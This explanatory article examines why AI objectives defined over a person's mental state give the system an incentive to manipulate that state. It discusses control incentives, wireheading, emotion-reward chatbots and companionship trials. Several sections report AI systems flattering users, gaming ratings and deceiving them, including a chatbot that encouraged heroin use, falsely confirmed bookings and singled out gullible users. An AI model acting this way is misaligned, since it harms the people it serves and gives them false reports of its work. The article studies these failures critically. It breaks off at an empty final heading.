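# AI objectives defined over a person's mental state, and the incentive to influence that state

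## Why a goal about someone's mental state rewards influence over it

Some AI systems have goals defined by a person's mental state. A companion chatbot should leave its user feeling better, a tutoring program should leave a student understanding fractions, and a personal assistant may be meant to make its owner more independent. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, see a problem with these goals because the system can raise its score by changing the person in ways that neither the person nor the designers had in mind. The *target state* is the mental state the designers want to bring about, such as wellbeing, understanding or autonomy. The *measure* is the observable stand-in they use to score the AI, such as a rating, a test result or a reading of someone's facial expression.

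The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong described two reasons an AI might manipulate people. It might need them to do something before it can reach its goal, which gives it a reason to manipulate their actions. Or its goal might depend partly on their mental states, which gives it a reason to manipulate those states directly. Armstrong thought that the goal of any reasonable friendly AI would include people's mental states, because it would at least aim to make them happy rather than miserable. So people should expect manipulation from most AI designs, including friendly ones.

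An AI that maximises a score has only the commitments its designers managed to put into that score. A good doctor also wants patients to feel well, but nobody takes that as a motive for drugging them, because the doctor has many other commitments. How widely Armstrong's argument applies depends on what it means for a goal to reward influence, and there is a formal account of that.

### Control incentives

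In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, an *agent* is a system that takes actions and receives a number, the *reward*, that depends on what happens next. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward, called the agent's *utility*.

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and the utility the agent receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) draws decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds and everything else as circles. An arrow from X to a circle or a diamond means that X may causally affect it. An arrow from X to a square means only that the agent knows X when it decides.

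*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender system that shows a reader either political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the reader's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion affect how often the reader clicks, which is the system's utility. The graph therefore has two routes from the decision to the utility: posts → clicks, and posts → opinion → clicks. The designers are happy for the system to use the direct route, by finding posts that suit the reader, but they do not want it to polarise the reader to get more clicks.

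Would the recommender gain anything from its hold over the reader's opinion? The definition in *Agent Incentives* answers this with a thought experiment. Keep the agent's best policy, but let one variable *X* respond as if the agent had taken some other action *d*, while everything else responds to the action it really took. If the swap changes the expected utility, for every optimal policy, then the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on *X*, or control incentive for short:

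$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility after the swap.

In an invented example, political posts make the reader angry and apolitical posts do not. An angry reader clicks on 50% of political posts and a calm reader on 30%, while either clicks on 40% of apolitical posts. The recommender's best policy is to show political posts, for a click rate of 50%. If it showed the same posts but the reader had the calm opinion that apolitical posts would have produced, the click rate would fall to 30%. Because the two rates differ, the recommender has a control incentive on opinion. Without the anger, it would do better to show apolitical posts and get 40%.

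The graph is useful because nobody has such numbers for real readers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits a control incentive on a variable if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through that variable, to a utility. ("Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least some numbers that fit the graph.) The path is necessary because the agent cannot change a variable that no path connects to its decision, and it gains nothing by changing a variable from which no path leads to a utility.

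If a mental state that is itself the goal takes the place of the reader's opinion, the utility depends on that state because the designers defined success that way. The system's actions affect the state, because a system with no effect on it would be no help to anyone. Together these links form the path action → mental state → utility, so every AI that has a mental state as its goal and some power over that state meets the criterion. Choosing a kinder target or a different training method does not change this.

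Everitt and colleagues stress in their reward-tampering paper that a diagram can establish the absence of an incentive to influence a variable but never its presence, because a variable may ignore the ones that point to it. This limitation rarely matters for a goal that consists entirely of a mental state. If the utility depends only on the state, then giving the state the value it would have had under action *d* yields exactly the utility of taking *d*. The incentive therefore exists unless every available action scores the same, in which case the AI can do nothing to advance its goal.

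A system that has an incentive to influence someone's mental state might not act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give several possible reasons: too little data, too little training, low capacity, or a training process that settled on another strategy that was good enough. They also note that the incentive depends on how easily the system can change people, and that a long planning horizon gives it more chances to do so, since no recommender can get a user addicted in a single step. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a related distinction between a control incentive, which concerns what optimal policies would gain, and an intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

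The theorem therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Armstrong's. It shows that the objective rewards influence, but whether a given system learns to earn that reward is an empirical question. Some evidence suggests that language models can learn to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which models became more persuasive after researchers trained them on feedback about whether the user was convinced.

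### The measure, and three ways to raise it

So far, utility has depended directly on the mental state. In practice, designers can't connect happiness or understanding directly to a reward signal, so they use a measure, and the path becomes action → target state → measure → utility. The diagram usually also needs an arrow from action to measure, because the action can affect the measure without changing the target state. The reward-tampering paper gives a toy example. An agent on a small grid earns reward for the diamonds that its camera shows in a goal area, and one tile adds a fake diamond to the camera's picture. The agent gets the highest reward by filling its view with fakes and then visiting the goal area.

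When a system is scored by a person's judgement, the person serves as the sensor, as a camera might in another setup. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that people must observe a system's behaviour to evaluate it, so the behaviour can change their feedback by influencing them. For example, a rater may approve a summary that sounds credible but misses the key points. The incentive to influence the person exists even in a single interaction, though longer interactions strengthen it.

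An old proposal shows what can go wrong. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested, in a passage that *Magical Categories* reprints, that engineers first build machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wire the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that a euphoria drug would satisfy such a goal, and that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy it too. (Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quoted the objection and replied to it.) The happiness recogniser would register a gain in all of these cases:

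- The target state improves by acceptable means. The machine cures an illness or finds a lonely person some company, and people smile because their lives have got better.
- The target state changes by objectionable means. The machine gives people the drug. They smile, and they really do feel happy.
- Only the report changes. The machine turns out smiling mannequins, and nobody is any happier.

An objectionable change can be more ordinary than the drug. *REALab* (2020), a simulated environment for studying tampering, uses the running example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and so easier to satisfy, and the ratings go up. The higher ratings are honest, but they come from a user whom the assistant has changed.

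Better measurement rules out the mannequins but not the drug or the games. If an instrument could read happiness without error, the arrow from the action to the measure that bypasses the target state would disappear, and a false smile would earn no reward. The arrow from the action to the target state would have to stay, because the machine could not help anyone without it. Curing people and drugging them both work along that arrow, and the graph does not distinguish between them.

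Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the same point with a series of examples, retold in an essay on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces. If the designers forbid it to interfere directly with the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. Each goal is closer than the last to what the designers wanted, but the outcomes do not improve. The last is arguably the worst, because an optimiser that can no longer fake the result has to alter the person to get it.

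The designers could respond by asking for happiness brought about in acceptable ways. That may well be the right goal, but then someone has to write down which changes to a person are acceptable.

### Influence and manipulation

*Influence* here is a neutral term for any change in a person's mental state that the AI causes, good or bad. It is measured against a *baseline*, which is what would have happened to that state under a default action or policy, often the AI doing nothing. The person's initial state makes a poor baseline because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, people change anyway, and many of the changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also treats preference change as natural, and compares how someone's preferences develop under the AI's policy with how they would develop under a reference policy. The right reference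 policy depends on the person's culture and stage of development, so even a neutral definition of influence requires choosing a baseline.

*Manipulation* is objectionable influence, but there is no agreement on where it begins. Ward and colleagues define it as intentional and covert influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the process of influence. On this account, a manipulator gets around a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, whereas a rational persuader offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Carroll and colleagues identify four elements in existing definitions (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and find problems with each. Harm, for example, can be hard to judge. Changing the default on an organ donor form greatly increases registrations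 through inertia, which could be seen as harmful because it bypasses deliberation, or as a good deed. Honesty doesn't rule out manipulation, since someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes.

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show why this matters for an AI whose reward depends on a person's mental state. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India used a scale from 0 to 100 to give their opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and faced decisions with real stakes, including one about money. In one version, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they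 gave it the same covert goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because either a sound argument or a manipulative trick can change an opinion, and the measure does not distinguish between them. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed. The model had instructions to push people, so the study does not show how often models do this without being told to. But it suggests that an AI scored only on someone's final beliefs would get no signal about how that person came to hold them.

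### The person as goal and the person as means

In the recommender example, the system was optimising for clicks, and the reader's opinion was only a means of getting them. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* makes the general point that if any of an advanced AI's goals involves steps that interact with its programmers or users, the AI has by default an instrumental incentive to optimise those people. For instance, an AI that follows instructions can predict more success in futures where it receives easier ones.

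Yudkowsky's companion page, *User maximization*, covers goals whose formula includes the user. Suppose an AI is told to choose the policy that maximises the probability that the user's instructions succeed. This poses no special problem if the instructions are a fixed input from outside the formula, but if they are a variable inside it, the designers have told the AI to optimise the user.

Leaving a person's mental state out of the reward does not remove the incentive to influence it if that state affects something the reward does depend on. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains that, in that case, the path from action to utility still runs through the mental state. In the recommender example, the reward counted only clicks, but the user's mental state affected what they clicked.

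The two situations call for different remedies. A recommender's objective can in principle ignore any clicks gained by changing the reader's opinions, because the recommender can also get clicks by showing people what they already like. If the goal is to improve someone's wellbeing or understanding, the objective can't ignore all gains made through their mental state, because improving that state is the whole task.

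### Why designers cannot simply forbid influence

Some researchers have proposed a cautious rule that counts all intentional influence on people as manipulation, even when it is harmless. Under this rule, nobody needs to decide which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any AI in contact with people will influence them, and that much of the value of these systems comes from doing so. They give the example of a reinforcement learning system that chooses the order of maths exercises. By design, it has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on it. People can also consent to influence or ask for it, as someone might ask a recommender to get them to learn more maths.

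A rule that permits only explanation faces a problem Armstrong raised, which is that honest explainers simplify, omit and emphasise just as clever manipulators do. Exempting advice and therapy is no easier, because a therapist who never changed a client's beliefs or feelings would have failed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case where AI influence was deep and arguably good. In a study of 2,190 people who held conspiracy theories, three exchanges with an AI lowered their belief by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. A ban on influence would have prohibited those conversations. The same report says measures against manipulation will probably also limit beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI, because policymakers and developers cannot precisely target the harmful part.

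## A chatbot rewarded for how its user feels

Emotional support aims to change someone's mental state. People who tell a chatbot about a quarrel or a bad day at work want to feel better afterwards, so a developer might reasonably train the chatbot on how they feel when the conversation ends. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent trained a language model this way with simulated users. The target state is a good mood, measured by an emotion score from 0 to 100 that the simulated user keeps during each conversation.

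### How the score becomes a reward

The simulated user is another language model, DeepSeek-V3, playing a character. Each character has a personality, a background story, a purpose for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as getting advice or praise. After every reply from the chatbot, a fixed prompt has the simulator work out, in order, what the chatbot was trying to express, whether the reply fits the character's purpose and hidden intention, what the character is thinking, and how the reply makes the character feel. The simulator then picks a change between −10 and +10, adds it to the score, and writes the character's next message in a mood that matches the new score.

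The conversation stops when the score reaches 100, when it falls to the bottom of the scale, or when the turns run out. The reward is

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

where $e_T$ is the score after the last turn. If a character stands at 50 and the last three replies earn +8, −3 and +10, the conversation ends at 65 and the chatbot's reward is 0.65. Training makes the replies that led to high final scores more likely.

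The simulator's prompt defines emotion as a combination of feeling and participation, so the chatbot can also raise its score by making the conversation absorbing. The chatbot's instructions during training were to improve its friend's mood "or to make your relationship with them closer".

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 of these scenarios and tested it on 100 others. Its average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best version, which reasoned in writing before each reply. The share of conversations that reached 100 rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 on the same test. The training only slightly reduced Qwen's score on a set of maths problems, from 77.8 to 76.6.

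### What the model learned to do

Wang and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in each reply at different stages of training. Praise became much more common, and "deep empathy" became about eight times as common in the best version. Advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare, although advice had previously lowered the score and now raised it in the best version. The researchers conclude that the reward taught the model real empathy and kept it from exploiting "low-effort shortcuts", meaning advice and analysis.

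Praise could just as well be the shortcut to making the user feel better. In one sample conversation, the character is upset because colleagues and a boss rejected an idea at a meeting, and the character's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise. A version of the model trained without the reasoning step suggests getting a bite to eat together later, which a chatbot cannot do. The character has not described the idea, but the model ends by calling it solid and "really sharp stuff", and the character feels much better.

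The "deep empathy" category has a similar problem. It includes working out what someone is really worried about, but also agreeing with the person's view through self-disclosure, and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a chatbot would have to make up. A rise in the category therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from understanding people better.

The researchers also report that models that did not reason first tended to settle on stock reassurance such as "I'm here for you", and that one training run collapsed partway through. A tougher set of simulated users, who disclosed less and warmed only to replies that met their hidden intention, produced worse chatbots. Trained on these users, the reasoning version scored 66.4 on the standard test and the other version 19.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved users give a weak model too little feedback to learn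 from. The chatbots trained on the standard users also did better on a test with the tougher ones (59.6 against 44.7 for the reasoning versions). This favours the researchers' explanation over the possibility that the standard users were simply easy to flatter, although the researchers say those users could respond well to general encouragement that missed what they wanted.

### Whether a simulator prevents reward hacking

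*Reward hacking* means raising a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Wang and colleagues say their design guards against it in two ways. The simulator works out each change in the score in written steps that a developer can read, whereas a reward model trained on examples gives a number without reasons. The wide variety of characters also makes it harder for one trick to work on all of them.

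A trained reward model can reward the wrong thing. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a companion chatbot with a reward model that judged whether a message sounded human. When they trained the reward model on messages without the surrounding conversation, it relied on style, and the chatbot produced text that sounded human but made no sense in context. A simulator that has to explain how a reply fits the conversation should catch some of these failures.

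"Verifiable" overstates how well the score can be checked. A program can check a maths answer against the correct one, but in RLVER the written steps end with a language model choosing a number, and there is no fact about anyone's feelings to compare it with. By default, the same language model played the simulated user in both training and testing, so a chatbot that had learned that model's quirks would also do well on the test. RLVER checked directly for hacking by looking at reply length and found that the higher scores did not come simply from longer replies, which rules out one form of hacking.

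Even a simulator that predicted a real person's feelings perfectly would reward false praise, because false praise can make people feel better. The simulator is prompted to assess whether a reply fits what the character wants, but not whether the reply is true or will do the character any good.

In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. The scoring prompt does not cover whether the character is right, so the chatbot has the same reason to reassure someone who behaved badly as someone who didn't. In another 66 scenarios, the character wants help reflecting on their own part in what happened, and in 66 more, the character wants a critical analysis of the problem. A chatbot trained on this mixture learns to challenge people who want to be challenged, but these may not include the people who most need it.

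Asking real people instead of simulated ones might not fix this. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) divides emotional support into soothing someone, helping them see things differently, and endorsing their account of who caused what or who was in the wrong. Lay raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that experts had confirmed, and they rated chatbot personas that differed in these respects as similarly helpful. If people often cannot tell that a chatbot has taken their side, their feelings about the conversation won't reveal it either.

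### Adding a second reward

One response is to reward something besides feeling. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, argue that someone in distress may first need soothing and later need help to rethink the situation or plan what to do. Their system, NeMo, gives separate rewards for emotional relief and for what they call cognitive growth. Each simulated user has its own curve that sets the two weights according to how aroused the user is. The weight on cognitive growth peaks at moderate arousal and falls when the user is very agitated or very flat. The remaining weight goes to emotional relief. NeMo also simulates up to three more turns of the conversation before it scores a reply, to catch delayed effects.

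Bo and colleagues started from the same Qwen model as RLVER and compared the two methods on their own simulator:

| Model | Emotional improvement | Cognitive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.12 | 56.69 |
| RLVER | 73.95 | 59.81 |
| NeMo | 88.86 | 69.31 |

RLVER's reward for users' feelings raised the emotional score by about 13 points and the cognitive score by only 3, as one would expect if a chatbot can make people feel better without helping them think. NeMo did better on both scores, but it had the advantage of training on the simulator that did the scoring.

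The second reward makes pure flattery less profitable, but it doesn't rule it out. When a reply helps one side and harms the other, NeMo drops the personal weights and counts the two equally, which Bo and colleagues say keeps a gain on one side from making up for harm on the other. The arithmetic allows it, however. A reply that improves feelings by 10 and sets back thinking by 4 earns

$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 4 = +3,$$

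so training can still favour it.

In some *EIBench* scenarios (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an angry user pressures the chatbot, which has to hold a boundary. *EIBench* defines success in these scenarios as a calmer user who is still willing to talk, even if they remain unhappy with the refusal. The score stops rising once the user reaches that state, which is sensible because the chatbot then gains nothing by pleasing them further. But the score still consists only of the user's negative emotion and willingness to engage with the chatbot, so a chatbot that gave in might also score well, unless the simulated user marked it down for that.

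### Pleasure as the only goal

These chatbots can only send text, which limits how much they can change anyone. The extreme case is a very capable AI that can act in the world and whose only goal is to maximise felt pleasure. People living ordinary lives get bored, hungry and sad, so a permanent supply of some euphoric drug would serve that goal better, and they really would feel wonderful.

If the goal counts pleasure no matter who feels it, even drugged people are an inefficient source of it. Their bodies spend energy on digestion and movement, and their brains do many things besides feel pleasure. The AI could get more pleasure from the same material by building simple minds that feel only bliss. Writers on AI alignment call matter arranged this way *hedonium*, and an AI with this goal would have a reason to replace humanity with it. Designers could remove that reason by counting only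 the pleasure of people now alive, but the AI's best plan would still be to drug them.

Whether these outcomes are failures depends on whether good feeling is all that matters. Hedonists about wellbeing think it is all that matters for a person's own good, and a consistent hedonist might welcome the drug. The best-known argument against this view comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You would feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You could choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you would not know that they were unreal. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

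Nozick thought that most of us would refuse, and offered three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is not courageous, kind or witty. And we want contact with a reality that people did not construct. If any of these reasons is good, one life can be better than another that feels exactly the same, so a perfect measurement of someone's feelings would leave out part of how well their life is going.

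The argument relies on our reactions, but people might refuse because they distrust the machine or dislike giving up the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility by asking people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Many chose to stay. This weakens the thought experiment as evidence that people value reality more than pleasure. The case against the AI still holds, though, because an AI that maximises pleasure would also plug in everyone who refused.

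The character whose unheard idea the chatbot praised is in a mild version of the machine, because they feel they have impressed someone but haven't. There may also be a practical harm. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) points out that people use their emotional responses to check their beliefs against the world. Someone who feels uneasy after a quarrel might ask whether they were unfair, and a chatbot that always validates them takes away their reason to ask.

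### Real users over a month

RLVER used simulated users, so it cannot show what happens to people who keep talking to a chatbot like this over time. The best evidence comes from two trials by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an existing model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", rather than training a chatbot on emotion scores. At the low end the model was cold and formal, while at the high end it showed personality and simulated emotion, disclosed things about itself and signalled that it cared about the user. RLVER's instruction to bring the relationship closer is aimed at behaviour similar to the high end.

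In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the UK talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (emotional and personal matters or UK politics) and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

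At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because those versions had lost some of their appeal and partly because people had come to like the cold ones more. People never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful.

Attachment, by contrast, increased: when the researchers asked people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, this sadness grew in every group, and faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. By the end, people who had talked to those versions scored about 6 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future, after allowing for how they felt at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

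Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute slightly overstated the result in a 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, when she said that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Kirk and colleagues measured people's stated intentions and how sad they felt, but did not track whether anyone later used companions more. Much of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. The pattern also didn't describe most people. When the researchers sorted participants by their individual trends, 23% had come to want the chatbot more and like it less, while 45% had come to want it more and like it more.

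Still, the chatbot's behaviour changed how common that second pattern was. The researchers estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics. The effects were strongest with moderately relationship-seeking versions, and people liked the most extreme version less. The typical model released in 2025 was closer to the moderate versions than to either extreme.

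The results on wellbeing matter most for a system like RLVER. Relationship-seeking versions put people in a better mood right after a conversation than the cold versions did, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing showed no detectable difference between the two kinds of chatbot. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit was probably very small. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

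A reward based on mood at the end of a conversation would have included the 2.5 points but none of the other effects. It would have favoured the relationship-seeking versions, even though they did people no measurable good over the month and left some of them wanting more of it while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about training on users' immediate preferences, which they say overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

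### The case for optimising for long-term wellbeing

If the problem is that the measure is taken too early, designers could measure later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position* (August 2026) that companies should offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing, and that people should be able to choose it. They define wellbeing as how far a conversation supports someone's functioning and life over time, which can involve discomfort now. For example, athletes put up with pain in training for something they value, and a good mentor doesn't praise every idea.

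Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once. Given every week for months, it can keep the person from facing the truth, and no test of a single reply will ever penalise it. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to build a reward that would, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty or comforting them without endorsing their view.
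- Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, and use its predictions to reward the earlier replies.
- Compare whole conversations by what happened afterwards, and prefer those that led to less regret or greater clarity.

Users would also choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks with them, and a coach challenges them. If the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly say why, and users could overrule it or change its role at any time.

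Anderson and colleagues answer several objections, including that long-term wellbeing is too noisy to train on. They accept that it is difficult to measure, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. They suggest using follow-up surveys only for evaluation at first, then for training once researchers have validated them. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but it is less clear whether they could ever be used to train a chatbot. With about 2,000 people and a month of conversations, Kirk and colleagues could not detect any difference in wellbeing between users of the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, and the effect of a single reply would be much harder to detect. Developers would probably fall back on the signals that are easier to measure, which are again stand-ins for wellbeing.

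Finding out how users' lives are going also raises a worry about surveillance. The paper proposes collecting as little data as possible, with consent and privacy protections. But it also proposes that the chatbot watch for growing distress, lost sleep, disruption at work and dependence on the assistant for everyday decisions. Detecting all of this requires a great deal of information about the user, even if the user agreed to it.

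Any definition of wellbeing involves contested values, so a chatbot that pushes back for your own good may push you towards someone else's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues try to limit this paternalism through choice, reversibility and openness about what each mode optimises for. They concede that opting in does not remove all of it, since defaults, labels and interface design still steer people, and they want those audited too.

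None of these safeguards removes the incentive to influence the user. After the user opts in, the chatbot's replies still affect their state of mind, and therefore the survey answers that determine the reward. The longer horizon also gives the chatbot more conversations in which to influence them. Suppose someone wants to finish a degree, and the follow-up survey asks about regret. A coaching chatbot could help them finish, but it could also gradually persuade them that the degree never mattered, and they would then honestly report no regret.

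Being free to leave gives users only limited protection, because the decision to leave depends on the same mental state. Users switch the mode off when they notice something is wrong or no longer want it, and the chatbot can affect both. In the companionship trials, some people wanted the chatbot more as they liked it less, and an off switch does little for someone who has come to want to stay. The chatbot's incentives also depend on how the developer scores people who leave. If a missing survey counts as a bad result, the chatbot scores higher by keeping people in the mode. If the developer ignores missing surveys, the chatbot's score improves when unhappy users quit before anyone surveys them.

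Anderson and colleagues make much the same point about trying to fix the problem through product design while leaving training alone. They argue that product features will have to keep counteracting a model whose training rewards something else. This objection also applies to opt-in menus and override buttons. These do limit the harm, because fewer people are exposed, those people have agreed to some influence, and anyone who notices a problem can get out. Anderson and colleagues also say that training should set explicit bounds on manipulation and unjustified agreement. Those bounds would act on the incentive itself, but to write them, someone has to decide which ways of making a person feel better about their life count as manipulation.

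## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

People who like a chatbot's reply tap a thumbs-up or a heart, so a company with millions of users can collect approval data constantly, without the simulator or survey that an emotion score needs. This makes approval the mental state developers most often optimise in practice. The target is the user's satisfaction, which is measured by these taps.

Users are more satisfied when the chatbot gives them better help, but they may also be more satisfied when it flatters them, talks them into something they enjoy at first, or hides a failure. For example, a user whose chatbot falsely reports a successful hotel booking is pleased until they find out that they have no room.

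### From a tap to a training signal

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Users don't react to most replies, and when they do, they are seldom comparing two.

A developer can train on such reactions directly. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses replies individually labelled good or bad, without needing pairs, to make the model more likely to write replies like the good ones and less likely to write ones like the bad. Alternatively, the developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies by how likely they are to get a heart, and then train the chatbot to write replies that score higher. The reward model can score replies that no user has seen.

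A chatbot can also have more information about a user than about an annotator. It usually has none about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. With a user, it may have a long conversation or a stored memory of earlier ones, which it can use to tailor its reply to the person rating it.

### Training on users who reward harmful replies

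Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when some users give high ratings to replies that harm them. The work dates from November 2024, when the team posted it as *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), and its models are small and old by today's standards. Most of the results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though the team found the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2. They built four kinds of situation:

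- **Therapy talk.** Someone describes a problem such as gambling, rage or drug use and is tempted to give in to it. "Gameable" users, as the researchers call them, give high ratings to replies that encourage them.
- **Booking help.** Someone wants a flight or a restaurant table. The booking tool always fails, but the user cannot see the error message, and they tend to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it.
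- **Advice on an action.** Someone is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping their medication. If they go ahead, they have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- **Political questions.** Someone asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that give away their own, and rewards agreement.

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the chatbot with KTO, and repeated the process with the new version. A third model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so none was repeated within a run.

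Llama had been through safety training, and at first it almost always behaved well. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The chatbot encouraged a chef who had survived an overdose to take heroin before a critic's visit. It confirmed restaurant reservations that it had failed to make, and it reassured a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug would make little difference.

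Much of this exploits rating habits that the simulated users had from the start, so the researchers call it "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. The advice situations come closest to the full path, in which the chatbot's action changes the user's mental state and that change raises the measure. The user arrives undecided, the chatbot leaves out the risks, and the user acts, enjoys it and gives a higher rating.

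### Two users in a hundred

Many real people who talk about their problems would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse, so the team also ran therapy talk with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. Each conversation came with a memory note that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies and everyone else ordinary good advice.

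The researchers illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife and wants to stop. The conversations are identical except for the character traits in the memory note. When the note described Mateo as receptive to feedback about his anger, the chatbot praised his courage and asked what lay behind his need for control. When the note described him as someone who believed the chatbot was infallible, the same chatbot called his staff and family weak and advised him to yell at his staff more often.

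The average ratings show why training favoured this split:

| Version of the chatbot | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

A chatbot that encouraged everybody's worst impulses would average only about 1.6 in the mixed population. The version that tells users apart averages 7.1, up from 6.7 before training, so a developer watching the average would think the chatbot had become slightly better at its job. Nearly all of that gain comes from the ordinary users, and the manipulated ones add only about 0.04 points.

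Deleting words like "gullible" from the chatbot's memory would not have helped. In follow-up runs, half the users were gameable and the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, yet the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In other runs it had no notes and had to identify gameable users from subtle differences in the opening message or from how the user replied. It made more mistakes in these runs. About 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

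In a blog post about the study, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable users probably matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris, for example, even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. If they are right, a very large service could have enough gameable users for a model to learn from, even if they made up far less than 2% of the total.

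### What the tests missed and the safeguards did

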